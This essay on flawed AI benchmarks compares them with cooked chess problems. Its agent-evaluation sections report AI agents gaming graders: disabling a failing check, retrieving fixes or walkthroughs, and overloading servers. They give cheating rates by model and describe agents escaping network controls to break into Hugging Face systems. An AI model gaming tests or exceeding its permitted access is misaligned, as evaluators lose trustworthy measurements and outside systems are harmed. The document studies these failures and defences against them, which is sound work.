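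But many weak cues could produce the same score. If the options let the model rule out one wrong answer in 540 items and two in the other 460, it would get a third of the first group (180) and half of the second (230) right, which also makes 410. No item's options would then reveal the answer, but every item would be easier than its author thinks. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator can shuffle the options and ask again several times. The model should keep getting an item right if the options reveal the answer, but it should miss most of the items it had guessed correctly at least once in the repeats.

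### Sentence pairs and visual puzzles

The test became well known in 2018 through natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset, paid workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each photo caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of them correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI with a different model, and did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried.

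The cues came from the workers' habits. Workers could quickly contradict a caption by writing that nobody was there or that somebody was sleeping, so words like "nobody" and "sleeping" pointed to a contradiction. They could quickly write something that had to be true by replacing "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

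The fault is visible only across the dataset. In each of these items, the premise and hypothesis do contradict each other, so a reviewer who checked the items one by one would approve them all.

RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, had a similar fault. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing and chooses it from eight candidates. The puzzle generator made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right answer, such as its size, colour or shape. A solver could therefore ignore the grid, find the most common size, colour and shape among the candidates, and pick the figure that had all three.

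A corrected version called I-RAVEN creates the eight candidate answers by varying three attributes, with two possible values for each, and using every combination. Each value appears in exactly four candidates, so neither value of an attribute is more common than the other, and models that see only the candidates score at about chance.

### Options without questions

More recent tests show the same weakness in benchmarks that developers still use to compare language models. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. The last column below applies the formula from the 1,000-item example to their results.

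| Benchmark | Chance | Score from options alone | Share given away, if the model only guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, which should make guessing much less useful. But a language model wrote the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues think this made the right one easier to spot. The raw scores are close, 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, but by the formula the share of give-away items nearly doubled.

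These scores come from a model trained for the purpose. When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same model with the options from MMLU-Pro, without this training, it scored 23%. That is more than twice chance, but it suggests that an untrained model misses many of the cues a trained classifier can find.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, without special training, on the answer options alone. The benchmark is 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes for testing candidates for appeal-court judgeships. The model saw each item's options eight times, in random orders, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time.

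Haiku's average score understates how strongly the answer options influenced it. Over eight trials, Haiku was right every time on 1,419 items (11.8%), where guessing would produce fewer than one such item. It was also wrong every time on 29.3% of the items, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. On those items a wrong option presumably looked more plausible than the right one, which lowered the average.

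One item is about what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The right option is to perform "minor" everyday transactions, and one wrong option is to perform "various" everyday transactions. Someone who knows the Civil Code may recognise, without seeing the question, that only the first phrase is legal language. Searching the text of Ukrainian legislation for the options found the right answer only 12.8% of the time, so exact quotation doesn't explain the result.

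This route is arguably a valid alternative if the item tests knowledge of the law, since a model that recognises genuine law is using that knowledge, but it is an invalid shortcut if the item tests whether a candidate can apply the law to a question, since the model never read the question. Ovcharov did not try the test on people, so a good Ukrainian lawyer might do just as well as Haiku.

Some formats leave much less to recognise. LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss university law exams, has 1,655 four-option items whose options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". Such options could still give away the answer, as RAVEN's did, if the right combination shared the most statements with the others. But GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% with the questions hidden, slightly below chance.

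### Free answers instead of options

An author can also remove the options. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model sees only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. This is similar to solving a chess problem, where the solver has to find the key without a list of options.

They tested the method on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark where a program can reliably mark free answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, multiple-choice marks agreed with the program's marks at only 0.26. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a very small model doing the matching. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer itself.

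Without answer options, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell by more than 20%, and the best models tested got about 60%. Not all of that drop is due to cues. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score 70%, so luck could account for ten points. Options also help in ways that many authors would accept, such as showing how precise an answer should be. Removing the options changed the models' ranking too, so the format affects how models compare as well as how high they score.

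Many multiple-choice questions don't work as free-response questions, because they make no sense without their options ("Which of these is true?") or would have several right answers. When Chandak and colleagues removed such questions, fewer than half of the items remained, and these leaned towards science and mathematics.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared multiple-choice and free-text answers for 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance if the model did its reasoning before seeing the options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored significantly better than they did in free text. An evaluator who needs to keep an old multiple-choice benchmark could therefore show the question first and reveal the options only when the model has finished reasoning.

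### Skipped steps

Hiding evidence from a model can also show whether it needs every step of a question. An item that a model can answer while skipping steps is the counterpart of a short solution in a chess problem.

For HotpotQA, a 2018 benchmark, people wrote questions meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. The model gets those two paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. The question's writer expected the model to use one paragraph to identify the animal as the bonobo and the other to find its former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the model can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

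Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model on questions meant to require two paragraphs. The model read each paragraph separately and could not combine them, yet it scored 67 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers, close to the best systems of the time. Graduate students also lost little when one of the two paragraphs was missing. On 200 questions where the first paragraph leads to the second, they scored 87 with all ten paragraphs supplied for each question and 82 without the first of the two.

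Min and colleagues then sorted 100 questions of this type by hand. Only 27 required both paragraphs. In 35, as with the bonobo, the irrelevant paragraphs were too weak to distract from the right one. Another 26 contained more information than the solver needed, and 8 involved only one step. The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

The 35 questions with weak distractors are perhaps the most interesting, because their wording is fine. Answering the bonobo question would take both steps if the other paragraphs described ten different apes.

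### How MuSiQue blocked the short route

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to design questions that require every step. They reasoned that a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete four steps only about 41% of the time. If it can answer the last step alone half of the time, skipping the first three works better. A good item should make skipping steps less successful than doing them all.

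Trivedi and colleagues built long questions by joining short ones. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before joining two questions, they hid the first answer in the second question, as in "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained models along with the paragraph needed to answer it and nine others. If the models could still answer, they rejected the pair because the second step did not depend on the first. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. They also dropped first questions that models could answer without the relevant paragraph.

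Finally, they surrounded each question with paragraphs that contained answers to other questions in the set, which made better decoys than ordinary Wikipedia text. A model limited to one paragraph scored 32.0 on the resulting dataset, compared with 64.8 on HotpotQA. It would have scored 59.2 without the check on pairs, so that check accounted for much of the difference.

That was good protection against the models of 2021. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested three current models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max). For questions a model had answered correctly, it deleted the evidence for one step at a time and counted how often the model could no longer answer. If every step were necessary, the figure would be 100%. It was 27.4% for MuSiQue and 16.6% for HotpotQA. Deleting the same amount of unrelated text made almost no difference to accuracy, so the models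 were not simply reacting to missing text.

MuSiQue did better than HotpotQA, but its questions could still be answered after nearly three in four deletions. One likely reason is that the questions come from Wikipedia, and a large model may be able to recall who succeeded Sam Nujoma without being given any text. The models used to filter MuSiQue could recall far fewer facts. Deletion alone can't distinguish recall from other routes to the answer, such as a second paragraph that contains the same fact.

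Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions in two ways. They replaced the people and things in each question with invented ones, so that a model could not answer from memory. They also added complete false trails. In one example, the right trail leads from Evan Hale's son to a manuscript he wrote and the museum that displays it. A false trail leads from Hale's nephew to a different manuscript and museum, so a solver who only looks for a museum finds two.

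After these changes, deleting a step's evidence prevented a correct answer 94.4% of the time. The new questions were harder, but the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of them correctly with all the evidence present. About two-thirds of the wrong answers were ones that planned false trails led to. The rebuilt set also separated the models better, widening the gap between the best and worst from 2.6 points to 15.0.

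Even a question that requires every step may reveal what the steps are. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) criticises questions such as one asking which dance academy the starring actress of a named television series attended. A model can follow the wording from the series to the actress to the academy, so the question is a fair test of carrying out the steps but not of working out which steps to take.

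### Whether the model uses the cue

A partial-input test shows that a route exists but, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) and Chandak and colleagues point out, not that a model takes it when it can see the whole item. A model that recognises the right legal option without the question may still read the question when it has one, and a model that remembers Namibia's second president may still find the name in the supplied paragraph. The tests therefore don't measure how many of a model's passes came by the intended route.

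Models sometimes ignore a shortcut they could use. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small or old models on arithmetic with an easy shortcut, such as working out 98 × 14 as (100 − 2) × 14. On four-digit problems, the models used the shortcut in fewer than 40% of their answers under ordinary step-by-step prompting, although the more capable ones could apply it when told to. These shortcuts are legitimate mathematics and the models had no reason to avoid them, so the result may not apply to cues in multiple-choice options.

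Gururangan and colleagues offered indirect evidence that models used the cues in SNLI. One of the best systems of the time scored 93.4% on the items their classifier had solved from the hypothesis alone and 72.7% on the others. But the first group may also be easier for a model that reads both sentences, because an obvious contradiction, for example, is easy to spot by any method.

A better test changes only the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* describes such a test for models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. The tester moves a cue to another part of the record while the real error stays where it is, so if the model changes its answer, the cue must be the reason. For sentence pairs, the tester can do the opposite, keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise. If the hypothesis is that the pets are sitting on a couch, the tester can replace a premise about dogs in a field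 with one about dogs on a sofa. A model that still reports a contradiction has relied too little on the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applies this general idea to models that see the complete item.

Raman and colleagues' comparison is also fairly strong evidence, because the same models did better once they could reason about the options and the question together. However, some of that reasoning may have been legitimate, such as putting each option into an equation to see which one fits.

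### What a failed test leaves open

It is tempting to read the test the other way round and call a benchmark clean when a model with partial input scores no better than chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show why this is a mistake. They added a meaningless code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and chose the pairs so that together they revealed the label:

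| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| **Premise has C** | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| **Premise has E** | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Each row and each column contains all three labels once. Somebody who sees only the premise or only the hypothesis learns nothing from its code word, but somebody who sees both can look up the answer without understanding either sentence. Hiding either half will never reveal this cue, because the cue depends on both code words.

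SNLI, a real dataset, has a weaker version of the same fault. A newer classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. When Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the items it had previously failed. In one of these, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying and the extra word was "camera". Children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling, so the word suggests a contradiction even though it doesn't itself contradict the hypothesis.

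### Adversarial filtering

The obvious way to repair a benchmark with give-away items is to delete them. In adversarial filtering, the benchmark's author runs a chosen model on every candidate item, often with part of the item hidden, and keeps only the items the model gets wrong. MuSiQue's check on pairs of questions was a filter of this kind. Some authors also filter wrong answers or irrelevant paragraphs, keeping those that lead the model to answer incorrectly.

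Ovcharov's filter removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight without the question, along with nine that had too few readable answers. This left 8,128 of the 11,990 items. Haiku scored 20.4% on these without the questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. By the formula for the 1,000-item example, these two models could each still work out the answers to about a third of the remaining items from the options alone.

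Part of a score like this can come from favoring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer to 29% of the filtered items. Its preference for A would produce a score of 28.7% by itself, so the result is little evidence of a leak. Ovcharov made the same correction for every model. GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above what its position preference would produce and Gemini 24.0, while 14 of the 18 models outside the filter had excesses of about 3 points or less.

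The two strong models might have memorised the questions, which have been public since July 2024. To check this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each item and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but without the question, it was no better at answering those items than the others. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, though testing a strong model trained before July 2024 would have been a better check.

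The filter found a real fault, since most of the items that Haiku could answer without the question could also be answered that way by other models. With the questions hidden, eleven of the twelve other models in the first round scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of the rejected items. But the filter missed cues that only a stronger model could use. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam could also miss such cues.

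Filtering can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no". The word then appears mostly in hypotheses that don't contradict the premise, so it becomes a sign of the opposite label. Filtering with a model has a similar effect, because it favours items where that model's preferred option is wrong. Ten of the twelve other models agreed with Haiku's blind choice 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% expected for unrelated choices. A filtered benchmark may therefore be unfairly hard for models that resemble the filtering model.

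Ovcharov also tried to repair items by replacing their wrong options with correct answers to other questions. Sonnet's score without seeing the questions fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. Ovcharov calls the new set just as exploitable, because a model could choose against its own preferences. This seems too pessimistic, since a model that avoided its first choice and guessed among the other three would score only about 28%, unless it could also tell which of those three was more likely to be correct.

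Retraining the same model can undo much of a filter's effect. When Min and colleagues gave their single-paragraph model HotpotQA questions with new irrelevant paragraphs, chosen to mislead it, its score dropped from 67 to 47. After they trained it on questions with paragraphs chosen the same way, its score rose to 60. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up selection from HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Models prompted with only the options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

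An adversarial filter rules out only the shortcuts its model can exploit, so it is closer to testing an endgame study with an engine than to searching every line of a mate in two. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will remain. That should catch more cues, but the benchmark will still need retesting when stronger models appear.

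## Agent tasks whose surroundings offer another way to pass

The author of a written question knows everything the model receives and can easily withhold part of it. In an agent task the model also has tools, and may spend hours searching the web, running programs and changing files before submitting a result. It can then also pass by using the task's surroundings, which are the computer it works on, the sites it can reach and the program that marks the result. A clear task with a correct reference solution can still be unsound if someone left a file in the wrong folder.

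Cybench is a set of puzzles from hacking competitions in which the agent has to find a secret string. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the benchmark and discovered that agents had found one of the strings in a configuration file.

### Solution contamination and grader gaming

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman summarise what CAISI found when it searched its old test records for such cases. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and its implementation, in a way that spoils the measurement. The model doesn't have to break a stated rule or know that it is doing anything wrong. According to CAISI's *Background*, only the evaluator's intention matters for measurement, not the model's. Cheating in this sense is close to what earlier sections called an invalid shortcut.

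CAISI divides it into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the real situation the task imitates. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent with internet access can look up a later version of the software and read the developers' fix, but a programmer facing a new bug has no later version to consult. Unlike contamination of the training data, this can affect a model trained before the benchmark existed.

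In grader gaming, the agent passes the scoring program without doing the intended work. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a check in the software failed when it shouldn't have. The model o4-mini switched the check off instead of fixing the cause, and the tests passed.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Category | Share of runs that passed this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
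| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real repair | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Disrupted a server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These percentages are shares of all runs, including failed ones, pooled across several models. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each tried 498 tasks once, so 0.2% is five runs out of 2,490. All five were by o4-mini, so the rate was 1% for o4-mini and zero for the other four models. The Cybench figure comes from three runs by GPT-5 and one by o3.

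### How CAISI searched the records

CAISI had far too many transcripts (full records of a run, with the model's messages, its commands and their results) for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it used three models to review them. Each reviewer receives the transcript, the score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. For each kind it finds, it gives a confidence rating from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported a detection if the average confidence was at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating.

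CAISI calls its rates lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. Ren and colleagues said the same of their rates for mathematics and science, but their count included their panel's false flags. CAISI's claim is more convincing because its staff removed the false flags by hand.

CAISI deliberately made early versions of its reviewers overzealous. One way to do this, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, is to have them flag every successful solution that differs from the intended one. A chess program looking for cooks does much the same, but its list is final, whereas people had to remove honest solutions from CAISI's list.

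Reading a small sample of transcripts by hand is not enough when cheating is rare. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a human reviewer catches 80% of violations, about 75 transcripts without a flagged violation are enough to rule out a rate above 5%. At a true rate of 5%, the reviewer would flag 4% of transcripts, so the chance of seeing no flags in 75 transcripts is 0.96 to the power 75, or about 5%. By the same calculation, ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,700 transcripts. The paper's automated reviewers found real flaws in five well-known benchmarks, but they missed some, and their accuracy varied widely between benchmarks.

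### Finding a cook and consulting a computer

CAISI's reviewers could flag any detection as an "unintended solution" if the cheating led directly to a pass. This separates successful cheating from attempts that earned no credit. On Cybench, for example, every model guessed at the secret string on at least one task, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests, but the grader restores the tests before running them. CAISI counts both as cheating strategies, though neither produced a pass.

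The flag's name could mislead a chess problemist, since a cook is also an unintended solution. CAISI adds the flag only to findings of cheating, so an agent that solves a puzzle honestly, by a method the puzzle's author hadn't thought of, should get no flag.

Two hypothetical solvers at the world chess solving championship illustrate the difference. One finds a cook in a two-mover and writes down its first move. This takes the skill that the round tests, and the solver gets full points even though the composer didn't plan that answer. The other secretly runs a solving program, which the WFCC rules forbid, and writes down the composer's key without using that skill. The first solver's problem is flawed, but the second's may be sound. A director who only compared the answers with the composer's solutions would question the first solver's answer and accept the second's.

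An agent that finds a walkthrough online is like the second solver. Its answer is correct, and only the transcript shows where it came from.

The CVE-Bench cases are harder to classify. The agent has to use a particular known vulnerability to cause some effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive, but several models simply overloaded the server instead. CAISI did not state in its instructions at the time that the agent had to use that vulnerability. The models therefore met the stated condition by a route that differed from the start, as a cook does. But finding a cook takes as much chess skill as finding the intended solution, whereas overloading a server takes little of the skill that CVE-Bench tests. In the terms used for written items, overloading the server is an invalid shortcut that the wording allowed.

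CAISI has since added a rule that counts such an attempt as a failure. It also relaxed a rule that had forbidden agents to look up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, because human researchers normally download the software's source code and inspect it.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. This definition is closer to the chess rule against computers. AISI counts attempts whether or not they worked, and every model it tested made some. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which can't be compared with CAISI's 0.3% because CAISI's figure covers only successes. As far as AISI knows, no cheated pass has entered its published results, because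 its staff review the transcripts by hand.

A set-up mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

### Higher rates in later models

CAISI's records come from models released up to the summer of 2025. Later counts are much higher, though part of the increase comes from counting differently.

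In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average and solved 26.1% without cheating, so passes that involved cheating made up about 15% of all runs. This 15%, rather than the 37.1%, is comparable to CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench, and it is about fifty times as high.

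Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, and the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating. An instruction against cheating led four models to cheat more.

Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful repairs on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the model retrieved the fix rather than deriving it. When Cursor blocked access to the software's history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped sharply.

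*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same benchmark across several models. It distinguishes unearned passes from confirmed violations, which require evidence that the model deliberately exploited something relevant to the grade. For example, an agent that wrote seven working tests in the wrong file got an unearned pass but committed no violation.

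| Model | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The results don't establish that the newest models have stopped cheating, because Luo and colleagues used existing records in which the models did not all have the same access to the internet and to the software's history. Some may have had fewer chances to cheat. The count also excludes failed tasks, and a model that gives up a shortcut may fail. This selection effect explains little of the fall for Fable, because on the 36 tasks that both versions passed, the rates were still 67% and 11%.

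How an evaluator counts these passes can greatly change the result. METR (2026), a research group, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half of the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The lower estimate is safer to rely on, but it could be too low, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have completed some of those tasks without cheating, as the models in Ren and colleagues' prompt experiments sometimes did.

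### Exposed, used, credited

A transcript can look suspicious even when the score is right, so for each run Shao and colleagues check whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the resulting answer received credit.

One of their cases meets all three conditions. The task was to design an efficient sorting procedure, and its description mentioned a publicly documented optimum with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted the published design, and its transcript shows no search for a design by the agent itself. The grader gave the submission full marks.

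Other runs fail one of the conditions. An agent may read a hidden file but not use it in its submission, or it may copy exposed answers into its submission but get no marks for them. The exposure doesn't inflate the score in either case, though the first agent would appear to have cheated to anyone who searched the transcript for forbidden files.

A score can also mislead even when the agent does nothing wrong. In one benchmark, an empty submission received full marks. Shao and colleagues record no shortcut use in this case but still count the score as misleading, because the fault lay entirely in the grading. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench is a similar case.

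Shao and colleagues applied the test to 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The highest rate was on Frontier Science, where 67.0% of 494 passing runs had a misleading score, mostly because the agent had found the paper the question was based on and copied from it. Several other benchmarks had no such runs. Five of the transcript sets contained only transcripts that had already looked suspicious, so their rates are a poor guide to the benchmarks as a whole.

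A language model made these judgements too. On a hand-labelled sample from Frontier Science, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. By the formula from Lee and colleagues, a judge with these error rates under-counts whenever the true rate is above about 41%, so 67.0% is probably too low. However, twelve genuine solutions is a small sample.

To estimate how much copying raised scores, Shao and colleagues compared runs that closely matched the source paper with runs that did not. The matching runs scored 0.850 on average and the others 0.403. Copying would then account for about half of the higher score, unless the runs that found the paper were also better in other ways.

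### Attacking the benchmark itself

Reviewing transcripts can only reveal shortcuts that some agent has already taken. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, look for shortcuts before agents take them. Their program, BenchJack, has an AI coding agent study a benchmark's code and then try to get the highest score without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and on nine of the ten benchmarks it reached a near-perfect score without solving a single task.

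Repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks. But BenchJack found new exploits when it attacked the repaired benchmarks, and the first round of repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four of them. Repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on these four, and to zero on two of them within three rounds. Reaching zero doesn't prove that no exploits remain, since BenchJack may have missed some.

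Such an attack proves that a route to a pass exists, but not that any particular model took it. Several groups have studied terminal tasks, in which the agent works by typing commands, and their results differ widely. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three models had explicit instructions to find shortcuts but could not see the grader's code. Luo and colleagues examined ordinary runs, in which nobody had told the models to cheat.

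| Who looked for a shortcut | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BenchJack, with the benchmark's code | 89 from Terminal-Bench | Nearly all exploitable |
| Three models told to find shortcuts | 1,860 from five benchmarks | 22% exploited |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary runs | 78 it had passed in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Violations on 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra in ordinary runs | 68 it had passed in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No violations |

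The tasks overlap only partly, so the exact ratios mean little. The last two rows give no reason to dismiss every Terminal-Bench score, though the first row alone might suggest doing so. Clean transcripts are not evidence that a benchmark is secure, because the next model may find an unintended route that the last one missed.

### Grading outside the agent's workspace

Wang, Li and colleagues blame many of the failed repairs on the design choice to have the agent and the grader share an environment. The evaluator usually has to run software to mark it. If the software runs where the tests and their results are kept, the agent's code may be able to change them, and the grader then relies on results that the agent could have written. A solving championship avoids this by having the solver hand in a sheet, which the director marks at another table.

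*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle twice in a system called SplitBench. When the agent finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a fresh environment and runs it there. A separate grader holds the expected answers, sends in the test inputs, and checks the outputs against those answers. The expected answers never enter the environment where the agent's code runs, so even code that took complete control of it could not read them or mark its own work correct.

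SplitBench converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, and its grading agreed with the original grading on 98.7% of attempts. Of the 429 attacks used to check the conversions, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. In a harder trial, hostile agents could read all of the grading code but not the expected answers, and SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Most of the others got through because the original tests were too weak. Separation can't fix that problem, which is left to audits that look for wrong answers and unclear tasks.

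Separation also doesn't stop an agent from finding a solution that is already on the web. To prevent that, evaluators have to restrict the agent's internet access and make sure the agent can't bypass the restriction. Houlamy and colleagues report that, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got past the network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while searching for material related to their tasks.

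Cutting off all internet access can make a test less realistic. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but in its cybersecurity tests it still lets agents install software and visit approved sites. In its transcripts, CAISI had seen agents use the internet legitimately, as a human competitor would, for example to read documentation or look up the factors of a large number.

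## How faulty items are reported and repaired

A chess composer can test a problem honestly and still miss a cook, and a benchmark author can miss a shortcut that a later model finds. Chess composition has a written procedure for dealing with cooks, which covers who may object, for how long, and what the composer can still save. AI benchmarks have no common procedure, but FrontierMath's large correction in 2026 can be compared with the chess procedure.

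### Objecting to an award

A tourney has a director, who receives the entries, and a judge, who ranks them. In a formal tourney, the entries stay unpublished until the judging is over, and the director normally removes the composers' names before sending the entries to the judge. In an informal tourney, usually run by a magazine, the problems appear in print first, so readers can report cooks before the judge decides.

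According to the WFCC codex, "the author alone is responsible for the soundness" of a problem. The director may test the entries, but only to avoid embarrassment after the award is published, so a composer whose problem has a cook can't blame the director for missing it.

Once the director publishes the award, anyone may object to it, whether or not they entered the tourney. They normally have three months and may object only on the grounds that an honoured problem is unsound or that somebody published it earlier (anticipation). They must supply the moves of the cook or the earlier problem as evidence. The director settles questions of fact, such as the date of an earlier problem, and the judge settles questions of taste, such as how much a partial resemblance matters. In the meantime the rest of the award becomes final, except that the ranking of the other honoured problems may still change.

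If nobody objects in time, the whole award is final. The cook in the 2006 study by Hornecker, Minski and Akobia turned up nearly eleven years after publication, far too late under these guidelines to challenge its fourth prize. Some unsound problems will therefore keep their prizes. But without a deadline, no award for studies would ever be final, because stronger engines and larger tablebases keep exposing faults in old studies.

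### Two claims from a world tournament

The eleventh World Chess Composition Tournament, a contest between countries, had a separate stage for objections before the judging. The WFCC's *11th World Chess Composition Tournament Claims and Replies* (2022) prints each claim and any reply. Claims could concern formal soundness, resemblance to earlier problems, or misprints. The organisers did not allow claims about a problem's theme or quality, and left the judging countries to assess the merit of each claim.

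One claim concerned a two-mover numbered A25. In one of its tries (first moves that nearly work), a white knight goes to h4. If Black then moves a rook to f5, either of two white knights can mate by capturing on g6, so the try contains a dual. The reply admitted this, called the knight move a random one that should not have been listed, and named a better try without duals. It added that a white pawn on h4 would remove the faulty try.

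The pawn would work because the knight could no longer go to h4. But it would have no other stated purpose, which is the usual drawback of such repairs. The repair might also have come too late, since in a formal tourney the codex allows no corrections after the closing date unless the announcement permits them.

In another claim, the judges were asked to compare entry A41 with a problem by Anatoly Slesarenko from the Russian championship of 2001–02. Both show a pattern called a Zagoruiko, in which the same black defences lead to different mates in several phases of play (the tries and the solution). According to the reply, Slesarenko's problem has three such phases and A41 has four, a difference described there as "epic". Claims against seven other entries were also based on Slesarenko's problem, so the judges had to decide several times how much an extra phase or a new defence was worth.

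None of the claims about two-movers involves a cook, as expected, since a program can list every key of a two-mover. Two of the claims concern duals in tries, and few composers check every line of every try for these. The claim about A25 got a reply, but the one about A47, where White has three different mates after the same black move, did not.

### Correcting the problem

A problem's priority date, used to decide which of two similar problems came first, is normally the date of its first publication. An unsound problem loses this date unless somebody publishes a correction within three years.

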